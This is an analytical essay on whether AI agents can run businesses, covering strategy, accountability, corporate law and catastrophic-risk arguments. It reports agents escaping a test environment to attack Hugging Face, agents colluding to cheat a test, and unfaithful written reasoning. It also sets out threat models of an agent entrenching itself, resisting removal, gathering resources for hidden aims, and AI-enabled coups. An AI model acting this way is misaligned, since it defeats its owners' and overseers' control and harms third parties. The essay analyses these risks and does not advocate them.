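At least one result is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can only restate the past. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests score them. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Applying the mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49 (7 × 7), and nobody had improved on that in this setting for 56 years.

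A model that could only repeat what it had read would have stopped at 49. Even if the AI only combined known techniques in a new way, that would not diminish its achievement, just as the Wrights still get credit for their work though they combined Lilienthal's records with observations of birds.

A computer can check a method like this quickly, though, so an AI can produce a thousand bad ones and discard them at little cost. Testing the add-on takes months and $100,000, and the firm can't rerun the year with a different product. Csaszar and colleagues note that evidence on a truly new strategy may take years to arrive, and may never arrive if the firm doesn't pursue it. AlphaEvolve's result shows that an AI can find a correct method that was not in the literature, but not that it can pick the right unpopular idea when nothing can check the choice beforehand. Experiments that compare AI with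 human strategists test that ability more directly.

The AI may not need to theorise. Csaszar and colleagues allow that it could find good strategies by prediction and search, without anything like human causal reasoning. They cite a remark attributed to Fred Jelinek, who ran speech recognition research at IBM, that the system got better every time he fired a linguist. But speech recognition is another field in which a computer can score every attempt.

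An agent that learns only from its own results could also get stuck with an inferior business model. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a market where every firm leaves strategy to an AI. Each AI chooses from an enormous catalogue of business models and sees results only for the ones it chooses. Eventually its forecasts become almost perfect for what the firms actually do, and each choice is the best one given those forecasts, which economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Better business models can remain untried because the AI never sees the results that would correct its low forecasts for them. If the subscription firm's agent wrongly predicts that accountants won't pay, it won't launch and so won't discover its mistake.

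In the model, a manager can restart the search by adding a business model that wasn't in the catalogue. But Neshenko and Ryall assume that people have this ability, so the result can't be evidence for it. They also point out that organisations run entirely by people have the same problem, and that managers have little reason to disturb a profitable routine. An owner could reduce the problem by making the agent spend part of its budget on options it rates poorly, but that would help only with options already on the agent's list.

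### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather the knowledge they needed, because it is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by using the spare space on half-empty steamers. Prices convey some of this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi added that people know more than they can tell. For example, most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't explain how.

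A salesperson who has visited accountants for ten years may sense that an accountant is only being polite about the add-on, but be unable to say what gave it away. Knight also observed that people read one another's intentions from a twinkle in the eye or the lines around the mouth, by imagining what is going on in the other person's mind.

Hayek was arguing against a planned economy. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes a revival of that debate, in which some scholars and policymakers think AI could let state planners overcome their old lack of information. Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School, however, has written on the limits of AI for such planning. Running a single firm is easier because it buys and sells at market prices, so an AI in charge would get the same help from prices as any other manager.

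Polanyi's point is a good argument against writing down rules for a computer to follow, but a much weaker one against systems that learn from examples. Software now recognises faces, Polanyi's own example, although no programmer told it how people do so. A model trained on enough recordings of sales calls, each marked with whether the customer later bought, might also learn to spot polite refusals, perhaps without being able to explain how any better than the salesperson can.

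However, the recordings have to exist, and much of what Mintzberg's executives knew had reached them in conversation and was in no file. Many customers would also object to being recorded. People also choose what to tell the boss. A salesperson who expects the add-on to fail may say nothing if it is the boss's favourite project, or understate demand to get an easier sales target. An agent can leave local decisions to people on the spot, as human executives do, but it then has to work out whom to trust, probably without having met them. These obstacles are serious for present systems, but they come from a lack of access, and more access would reduce them.

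### Never, or not yet

A problem is uncomputable, in the mathematical sense, if no step-by-step procedure gives the right answer in every case. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether it will ever stop. Nobody has proved a similar result about the decision to launch an add-on. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that nobody has yet found anything non-computable in the universe. Walczak objects in *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability* that the word "computable" carries far too many hidden assumptions in arguments about AI.

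Townsend and colleagues use a different idea, computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if letting it run is the quickest way to learn how it ends. Markets may well be irreducible. But an irreducible process is still computable, and a human founder can't learn its outcome any sooner either.

In his essay for the Mises Institute, Klein argues that because language models choose each word using probabilities, they operate under risk and not Knightian uncertainty, and so can hold only derived judgement. This confuses the probability a model gives to its next word with a probability about the market. A model can generate text saying that nobody knows how strong demand will be and that the firm should run a pilot. Klein acknowledges that people disagree strongly about whether such systems can produce novelty. He also says that an agent can't hire or fire itself or widen its own authority.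 This is equally true of a human manager, and it follows from who owns the firm.

Despite their paper's title, Felin and Holweg allow in a footnote that later AI systems might reproduce the reasoning they describe, so their argument is about the models of 2024. Felin's 2026 essay takes a stronger position. Csaszar and colleagues summarise it as saying that AI cannot do strategy because it is backward-looking by construction. This objection applies better to a model answering from its training data than to an agent that runs a trial and changes its plan in response to the results.

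*Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) disagrees, arguing that any testable version of the claim that AI lacks entrepreneurial judgement is already failing. Its title refers to the "God of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science hasn't explained yet. The argument may be right for decisions with quick and clear results. But a new business can take five years to show whether its idea was good, and no AI agent capable of starting one has existed that long.

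## The view that someone who can be held to account must be in charge

Some people would refuse to put an agent in charge even if it had excellent business judgement, because whoever heads a firm has to answer for its mistakes. If the subscription firm's price rise goes wrong and the firm can't repay a loan, the lender will want an explanation and somebody to pay. Bryan Ackermann, who heads AI strategy at the consulting firm Korn Ferry, says in its *The CEO's Hidden Helper* (2026) that "the buck stops with a person, not an agent". Even Skyfall AI's Kaheer Suleman wants people to stay responsible to some extent.

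More capable models wouldn't settle this objection. Its strength depends on what accountability consists of, because an AI system can provide some parts of it but not others.

### The parts of accountability

Someone in charge has to be able to give reasons for their decisions, and in principle an agent can do this well. Its harness can record every query, message and payment, and the reasons the model wrote down at the time. A firm can also rerun an agent's decision, which it can't do with a person's. If the agent wrote that it raised a price because a rival had, an investigator can delete the rival's price from the record, run the model twenty times and count how often it still raises the price.

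Such checks are necessary because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones behind its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning said so only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Those models are old, but newer ones may not be easier to follow. Nat Purser, who works on AI auditing policy, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. Human executives also make up reasons afterwards, but a court can question them under oath and jail them for lying, and it has no similar power over an agent.

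Whoever runs a firm also needs authority to bind it, for instance by signing a lease. Software has had some of this authority for decades. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person has read the terms. The contract binds the firms that use the programs. In 2024, Air Canada tried to avoid this kind of responsibility by suggesting that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could travel first and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument and made it pay.

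In practice, an agent may fail at the identity check. In Sweden, signing a contract or applying to an authority usually requires BankID, an app tied to a person's national identity number. Ynet, an Israeli news site, describes what happened when Andon Labs had an agent called Mona run a café in Stockholm. Mona couldn't get a BankID, so it could only consider suppliers that didn't require one. It took a three-year fixed electricity contract from Vattenfall and arranged fibre internet with Bahnhof by email. A human colleague with a BankID could have quickly solved the problem, but the colleague would then have been the one signing.

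Of the requirements of accountability, bearing loss or punishment is the one an AI system is least able to meet. It owns nothing that a court could seize and has no liberty to lose. Its owner can retrain or delete it, which may prevent a repeat but compensates nobody, and there is little reason to assume that the prospect would deter a model as prison deters a person. Companies can't go to prison either, but they have their own money to pay fines, and their managers are sometimes prosecuted.

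Staff, lenders and the public also have to trust whoever is in charge. An agent can build up a record of paying bills on time, but a small firm's bank often wants more than that. The US Small Business Administration, which backs loans to such firms, normally requires anyone who owns 20% or more of the business to guarantee the loan personally, and an agent has no house or savings to pledge. Employees need somebody to sue over unpaid wages, and in the shop that an agent manages for Andon Labs, the formal employer is Andon Labs. A good record is also a weaker reason for trust when the owner can replace the model overnight, because the new model may keep the old one's name and memory file but behave quite differently.

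### Responsibility gaps

The moral form of the argument goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Matthias started from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over it. Someone who operates a conventional machine meets that condition, because the manufacturer can say how it will behave. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, and neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Blaming them would therefore be unfair, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

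The argument's weak step is inferring that people are blameless for what they couldn't predict. Someone who keeps a tiger can't predict whom it will bite, but they chose to keep it, and in many places the law makes them pay however careful they were. Similarly, Sven Nyholm argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that robots normally act in partnership with people who set their goals and can stop them, so those people are responsible, much as a supervisor is responsible for a subordinate.

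Nyholm's reply works well for the subscription firm if one owner chose the agent, set its budget and could read its logs. It works less well if one company trained the model, another built the harness, a director approved the purchase and a manager wrote the instructions. Each of them contributed to the bad decision and can blame the other three. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci also distinguish having no one to blame from having no one who can explain what happened, whether to the people affected or to the public. They add a gap in "active responsibility", where people may no longer feel it is their job to prevent harm. A compensation fund could pay the victims without closing any of these gaps.

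Some have proposed filling the gap by making the AI itself responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would then have to make good any damage they caused. The Commission didn't take up the idea. On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Unlike Matthias, who feared that no human would be responsible, the pope assumes that some human is and fears that a new legal person would hide them. Air Canada's defence supports the pope's concern, since the airline tried to shift responsibility to a separate legal entity when it faced a bill.

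### Who may be a director

Company law mostly supports the view that a person must be in charge. Most of the largest American companies register in Delaware, where section 141 of the *General Corporation Law* requires a board of directors to manage the company or direct those who do. Each director must be "a natural person", which means a human being and not a company or a program. *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, a lawyer's note, lists the same requirement in California and Nevada.

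Section 142, on officers such as the chief executive, has no such condition. It lets the board decide which officers the company has and what they do. An AI system probably couldn't formally hold an office, since the section refers to offices held by a "person" and to officers who resign in writing. But nothing in it stops a board from letting an agent do the chief executive's work while a human holds the title.

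According to the official notes to section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006*, British law requires only one of a company's directors to be an individual. The others can be companies, so an AI that controlled a company could in effect have a seat on a board with a single human. In 2015 Parliament passed a rule that would require every director to be an individual, but the published text of the Act still contains the older rule.

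Some American scholars want to relax the rule. The law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson have proposed letting specialist firms serve as boards, an idea Bainbridge summarises on Oxford Law Blogs (2017). Imahn Milani Daeenabi, in the Hastings Law Journal, would let companies appoint AI directors alongside humans and firms. The case for firms is stronger because a firm, unlike software, has assets, carries insurance and can be sued. This difference would matter less on a mixed board, because its human members would still be answerable for what the board did.

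Several state legislators want to keep AI systems from running companies. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company. AI systems could not own property or be held liable. The owner or user who directed or employed the system would be responsible for any harm, even if the system had been called "aligned" or "ethically trained". In some cases, a victim could also hold the people behind a company liable, for example if they had deliberately left an AI subsidiary with too little money to pay for damage.

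The Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, says the aim is to keep humans firmly in control, according to Fox News. He chairs the House Technology and Innovation Committee, where the bill was still pending in April 2026. It will lapse unless the legislature passes it by the end of the year. A Missouri House bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, contains a similar ban. Neither bill would prevent an owner from doing whatever an agent recommends, as long as a person signs. Ohio's would require "proper oversight", and courts would presumably have to decide what that means.

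### An AI with a seat on the board

The clearest case of an AI on a board is SKAI, a system that Kazakhstan's government appointed in September 2025 to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that owns much of the country's oil, mining and railway industry. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presented SKAI as a digital independent member with voting rights. Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reported that SKAI could vote on strategic, financial and governance matters, and that its developers had trained it on the fund's internal documents going back to 2008.

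The board has real power on paper, since it sets the terms of large bond issues and decides on buying or selling stakes of 10% or more in other companies. But SKAI is one of eight members, and the board decides by simple majority. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings after its election. The audit and nomination committees, which examine matters before the board votes, have only human members. The report doesn't list votes by member, so outsiders can't tell whether SKAI ever disagreed with anyone.

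Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that Kazakh law allows only natural persons on the board of a joint-stock company. Samruk-Kazyna replied to a shareholders' association that the government elects its board under the fund's own special law, but that provision covers who elects directors, not who is eligible. Ospanov also asks who signs when the board votes by absentee ballot, as it did for 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025, because a director may not delegate the job.

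Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund's group to consider getting a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision because SKAI took part in it. Adding a director that can't be held liable has therefore created a new risk, which investors want a human institution to cover. Later documents describe SKAI more modestly. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft prospectus for the national railway, calls it an additional member "on a pilot basis" and lists it apart from the four independent directors. IT specialists told Fergana, a Central Asian news outlet, that the appointment was a publicity stunt. That may be too harsh, but nothing published shows SKAI directing the fund.

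Other appointments carry less power. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi appointed a system called Aiden Insight as a board observer. It analyses discussions as they happen and offers suggestions, but it isn't a director. A Chinese games company gave the title of chief executive to a system called Tang Yu. Korn Ferry notes that Tang Yu won a prize as China's best virtual employee in 2024.

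### Companies with nobody in them

An AI might not need a seat on a board at all. Many American businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs), which have owners called members and don't need a board. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern described how one could end up under the control of software:

1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
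2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. The person resigns, and the company has no members left.

The company can still own property, sign contracts and go to court, so the program controls a legal person without being one. A model statute that many states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, and Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this. But Matthew Scherer argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that the statutes don't permit such a company. The question doesn't seem to have reached a court.

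For Bayern, this was mainly a way for existing law to accommodate autonomous software. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thought the method worked and the results would be dangerous. A business with no human controller has its biggest advantage over ordinary firms in crime, because there is nobody to imprison. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another jurisdiction if one state tightens its rules. American rules have, if anything, become looser since then. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a law that would have required them to report who owns or controls them.

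LoPucki's scenario still needs a bank, a landlord and suppliers willing to deal with a company when no human will identify themselves. Mona's trouble with BankID suggests that this could be a considerable obstacle in some countries. The obstacle is smaller where a criminal can pay someone to sign, or where a business runs on cryptocurrency.

Bayern's company doesn't satisfy anyone who cares about accountability. People it harms can sue it and collect whatever it owns, but once the money runs out they have nobody else to pursue.

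### Bonds, insurance and owners

If the difficulty is that an AI has nothing to lose, one remedy is to put money at stake. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the underlying problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the yearly chance of an accident from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The accident would do harm *H*, and the firm has assets *A*. The precaution is worth taking for society as a whole if

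(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *c*

but it pays for the firm only if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*H*, *A*) > *c*

because the firm can't lose more than it has.

Suppose the subscription firm has $300,000, and a leak of its customers' data would do $5 million of damage. A yearly security review costing $20,000 would cut the chance of a leak from 2% to 1%. This would reduce the expected damage by $50,000, so the firm ought to do it. But the firm can lose only the $300,000 it has, so its own expected saving is $3,000, and an agent told to maximise profit would skip the review. A human owner protected by limited liability has the same financial incentive, though she might also worry about her reputation or her conscience.

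A bond is money set aside that the firm forfeits if it does harm. The review is worth buying only if the firm has at least $2 million at stake, since 1% of that is $20,000, the cost of the review. The firm would therefore have to post a bond of $1.7 million on top of its assets. Delaware's section 142 already allows companies to secure the fidelity of their officers and agents with a bond. Compulsory insurance would need less cash. Ignoring the insurer's costs, full cover would cost $100,000 a year without the review and $50,000 with it, so the agent would save $30,000 after paying for the review.

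This works only if the insurer can check that the review took place and can estimate the risk, and AI-run firms have hardly any history to base an estimate on. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. Insurers may become more willing to cover AI-related claims as claims accumulate. Even then, insurance would compensate victims and encourage care, but it wouldn't provide a person who could explain the decision or go to prison for fraud.

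The simplest arrangement is a human owner who answers for the results, as employers have long done for their employees. This suits a café or a small online shop, where one person can read the reports and stop the agent. It works much less well for a large listed company, because a pension fund that owns a thousandth of the shares can't supervise the company itself, which is why such companies have boards.

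### A director who cannot follow the decisions

Suppose the subscription firm appoints a human director to satisfy the law, and she approves whatever the agent proposes. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered a similar director, Lillian Pritchard, an elderly widow who sat on the board of her family's insurance brokerage. She never read its accounts, and her sons took millions of dollars of clients' money, which they recorded as loans. The court held her estate liable for more than $10 million. It ruled that someone who knows too little to do a director's job should learn or refuse to serve.

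A nominal director is accountable in law, but this may not do much good. If the agent makes 400 decisions a day and she spends two minutes on each, she needs more than 13 hours to review them, so she will mostly click "approve". The threat of a lawsuit can't improve decisions she doesn't understand. *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes people in this position. They take the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

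A director might not have to pay for the losses from an AI agent's bad decision. Section 141 of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on experts chosen with reasonable care. Legally, an AI agent is not an employee or a person with expertise, but its output might count as a company record, or an officer might pass it on in a report. If courts accepted that, possibly nobody would have to pay for a bad decision made in good faith.

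A manager can be really accountable for an AI agent's work without checking all of it, just as the head of a company with 10,000 employees doesn't check everything they do. She could set price ranges and spending limits in advance, read a random sample of decisions, and review anything large or hard to reverse in time to refuse it. Then she could fairly be held to account for the limits she set and for continuing to use the agent.

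Strategy is harder, because the decisions are few and large, and she may not be able to follow the agent's case for entering a new market. If she can't, refusing would be as arbitrary as agreeing. She could honestly answer only for having trusted the agent, given its record. Human boards often trust a chief executive on much the same basis, and Korn Ferry cites a finding that nearly 80% of executives question the data behind their decisions only sometimes or rarely. But a board can dismiss a chief executive, who has a career to lose.

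The need for accountability is a good reason to have an identifiable person who can refuse, explain and face penalties, but it doesn't show that this person must also devise the strategy.

### Who has to answer now

The largest test so far concerns an AI developer rather than an AI-run firm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to a complaint filed on November 16 by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI had called the attack evidence that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed" (quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Bonta's office called it "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI had chosen to test, in a flawed environment, models it knew to be dangerous.

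OpenAI could have known that an attack of this kind might happen even if nobody there foresaw this particular one, just as a tiger's keeper knows it might attack someone without knowing when. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which California offers as evidence that the company knew of the risk. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

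California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. No court has yet ruled on the claims. The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000 per defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI. But a court might count far more violations, and an order restricting how the company tests its models could cost it much more. In a June 2026 complaint about harm from ChatGPT, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs also seeks to hold an individual, Sam Altman, personally liable.

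Members of Congress have made several proposals on who should pay when AI systems cause harm. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford rank it among the strongest AI bills so far (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The earlier AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, a business that uses an AI system could be liable under that bill for misusing or substantially altering it. Otherwise, the business could ask a court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is solvent and within the court's jurisdiction.

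Suppose the subscription firm's agent, without being told to, breaks into a rival's computers to read its price plans. Under the SAFE AI Act, the rival could sue the company that built the model. Ohio's bill would hold the subscription firm liable first, and the developer would be liable only for negligence or a defect. An owner who never has to pay damages has little reason to watch the agent, while exempting the developer gives it less reason to build an agent that doesn't break into computers.

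## The view that AI should not be put in charge even if it is able

Damages and insurance work only while courts, insurers and owners can enforce them. Some researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI think organisations run by AI could eventually weaken all three. Better agents wouldn't reassure these researchers, because people give more responsibility to agents that do well. Most of the researchers want people to keep making the important decisions, though few want to ban AI managers outright. Some would also limit what AI systems may own.

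### Why this ability counts as a warning sign

AI companies mostly test for abilities that lead to one kind of harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The ability to run an organisation is more general, because a firm can pay for skills or resources that its leader lacks. For example, an AI agent that can't work in a laboratory can hire a chemist. It can also use contracts to commit other people to act months later and, if it can plan over the long term, use many small deals to achieve one purpose.

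Suppose the subscription firm's agent puts its own position ahead of the owner's interests. It could keep profits in the firm as a reserve, hire managers who like working with it, and sign a five-year computing contract with a heavy penalty for leaving. All of this is legal, and an auditor might call it prudent. Human executives do it too. In *Management Entrenchment* (1989), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described how managers choose investments that make them expensive to replace. But a human executive runs only one or two firms and eventually retires, while copies of one model could run thousands of firms, all with the same fault from training.

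Researchers have described three ways that putting AI in charge could end in catastrophe, only one of which requires an AI system with aims of its own.

### Competition pushes people out

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to take it. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this dependence roughly as follows:

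1. AI systems become better and faster than managers at choosing investments and suppliers. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't.
2. AI replaces most employees as well. People have less to spend, and their strikes and boycotts lose force.
3. AI-run firms trade more with each other, and less of what they produce is for households.
4. Governments get their taxes from these firms instead of from workers, so they have less reason to listen to voters. Some oil states are already in a similar position.
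5. The firms use their wealth to lobby against limits on AI. In the worst case they outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

Nobody has to break the law at any point, and every agent may be doing what its owner asked.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a similar story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software sold to assist managers ends up replacing them, sometimes including chief executives. Automated firms in construction, materials and utilities then form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Their boards can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Critch gives two other versions, one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers and one in which banks automate to avoid falling behind, and both end the same way. He thinks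 competition drives the result regardless of who takes each step, so making one company's AI safe, or shutting it down, wouldn't be enough.

How quickly cautious firms lose market share depends on how much their rivals gain by dropping human approval. Suppose firms that keep human approval start with half of a market and grow by 5% a year. If their rivals grow by 10% a year, the cautious firms' share falls to about 20% after 30 years. If their rivals grow by 6%, it falls only to 43%. There is hardly any evidence yet on which growth rate is more realistic, because so few firms have let an AI direct them.

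The weakest part of the argument concerns owners. If agents do what owners want, a fully automated firm still works for its shareholders, who need food and clean water like everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues reply that automated markets may become too fast and complicated for people to steer. They also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrialists despite starting out far richer. This is a good reason to expect owners to lose influence, and people who own no shares would depend on redistribution. But the aristocrats didn't starve, and extinction would require owners to lose control of their firms altogether, which is a much stronger assumption.

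*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. A government facing mass unemployment might well interrupt that progress, particularly early on, while voters still matter.

### A few people stop needing everyone else

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that ambitious people could use AI to seize power. People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers and officials, just as a chief executive who wants to falsify the accounts usually needs help from the finance department. Any of these helpers can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist.

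The route begins when the head of a government, an army or an AI company replaces such staff with AI systems. The leader then makes the systems obey him personally, either openly or by having someone train a secret loyalty into them. Later models might inherit that secret loyalty if the existing ones help to build them. He also keeps the most capable systems from everyone else, which gives him an advantage in planning, hacking and weapons design. When he breaks the law, he doesn't need the cooperation of anyone who could refuse. AI's ability to run organisations matters here because without it, a ministry full of AI clerks would still need people to coordinate them.

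A coup using AI requires systems that can replace the people who could stop it by refusing to take part, which in most countries includes soldiers. The systems must also follow illegal orders, and courts and rivals must lack comparable AI. Of these conditions, developers have the most influence over whether the systems follow illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with a coup and auditing them for secret loyalties.

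That advice seems to conflict with the wish for agents that accept human control. An agent that refuses illegitimate orders has to judge which orders are illegitimate, and it may judge badly. It can reduce the conflict by refusing an order but still letting its owner switch it off. A leader who relies on AI to take power also takes a risk, because he has to give the systems so much access that they could keep the power for themselves if their goals differed from his.

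### An agent gathers resources for its own ends

The oldest of these worries is that the AI itself may have different aims from the people it works for. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that systems with very different final aims would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. For example, more computers would help an agent whether its only aim was to prove theorems or to sell subscriptions.

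Suppose training leaves an agent with an aim its developer didn't intend, and the developer's tests miss it. An owner puts the agent in charge of a firm because it earns good returns. The agent spends part of the earnings on computing power, staff and shares in other companies, and each purchase looks like normal expansion. After some years, lenders, employees and customers depend on it so heavily that removing it would ruin the firm. It can then start to ignore the owner's wishes.

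Critch describes a very fast version of this, in which developers release automated organisations that broker deals for a share of the profits. There are five of them after a month and dozens after two. They trade for computing power, start their own AI research and sign contracts with mining and construction companies. In the second half of the year, one buys controlling shares in major real estate companies and begins building free homes. Most people are delighted, so governments are slow to object, and by the time they want to stop the organisations, they can't. The timetable is hard to believe, since getting permission for a single mine often takes years. But companies buy shares and hire builders every day, and nobody would think to investigate that.

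An agent with a hidden aim would have to keep it for years, even as its underlying model was replaced and its owner could read the files that store its memory. Identity checks could also delay it, as they delayed the café agent Mona. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether models could copy themselves and obtain resources, and found that they could rent cloud computers but struggled with identity checks. Those models are old now, and an agent that already runs a legitimate firm can have an employee do the paperwork.

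Agents in business simulations have fixed prices and deceived others, but mostly to make the profit they were instructed to seek. In July 2026, around 1,200 OpenAI agents also coordinated without permission while trying to cheat on a test (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026; Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). Cheating on a test is a much shorter project than taking over a company from within. So there is reasonable evidence that agents will break rules together, but little so far that they hold on to private aims for years.

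### What the safety frameworks measure

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and the use in high-stakes settings of misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims that people didn't intend, but none of these thresholds concerns running an organisation.

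The high-stakes threshold comes closest. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide what they are doing. The system must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors, and later perhaps in government. The threshold would almost certainly cover an agent directing an AI company, but not one running a café.

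Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses current models against this threshold. It rates catastrophic harm from customers' use of the models as less likely than harm from use inside Anthropic, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A customer's AI-run firm would presumably count as outside use. Anthropic lists among the limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, or may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

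The research threshold measures something narrower than directing a company, since a human chief executive could still choose every project even if it were met. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as met if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

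One of Anthropic's recommendations for this threshold does address the danger from a small group. Anthropic says companies will probably need controls that stop employees, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on internal use of the models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, which includes acquiring resources, as research areas without thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) also covers harmful manipulation and whether a model could reason about its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. Neither version has a threshold for directing a company.

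A threshold for the ability to run an organisation might help guard against an agent that gathers resources, but it would be hard to define, since an AI running a small business such as a vending machine poses no threat. It would do little about competition between firms, which could cost people their influence even if every model passed its tests, because the danger comes from how many decisions firms hand over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. An AI company can't measure either by testing a model, so a statistics office or a regulator would have to collect the figures from firms.

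### The case that institutions will adapt

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. In 2025, two of them argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a separate species. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories.

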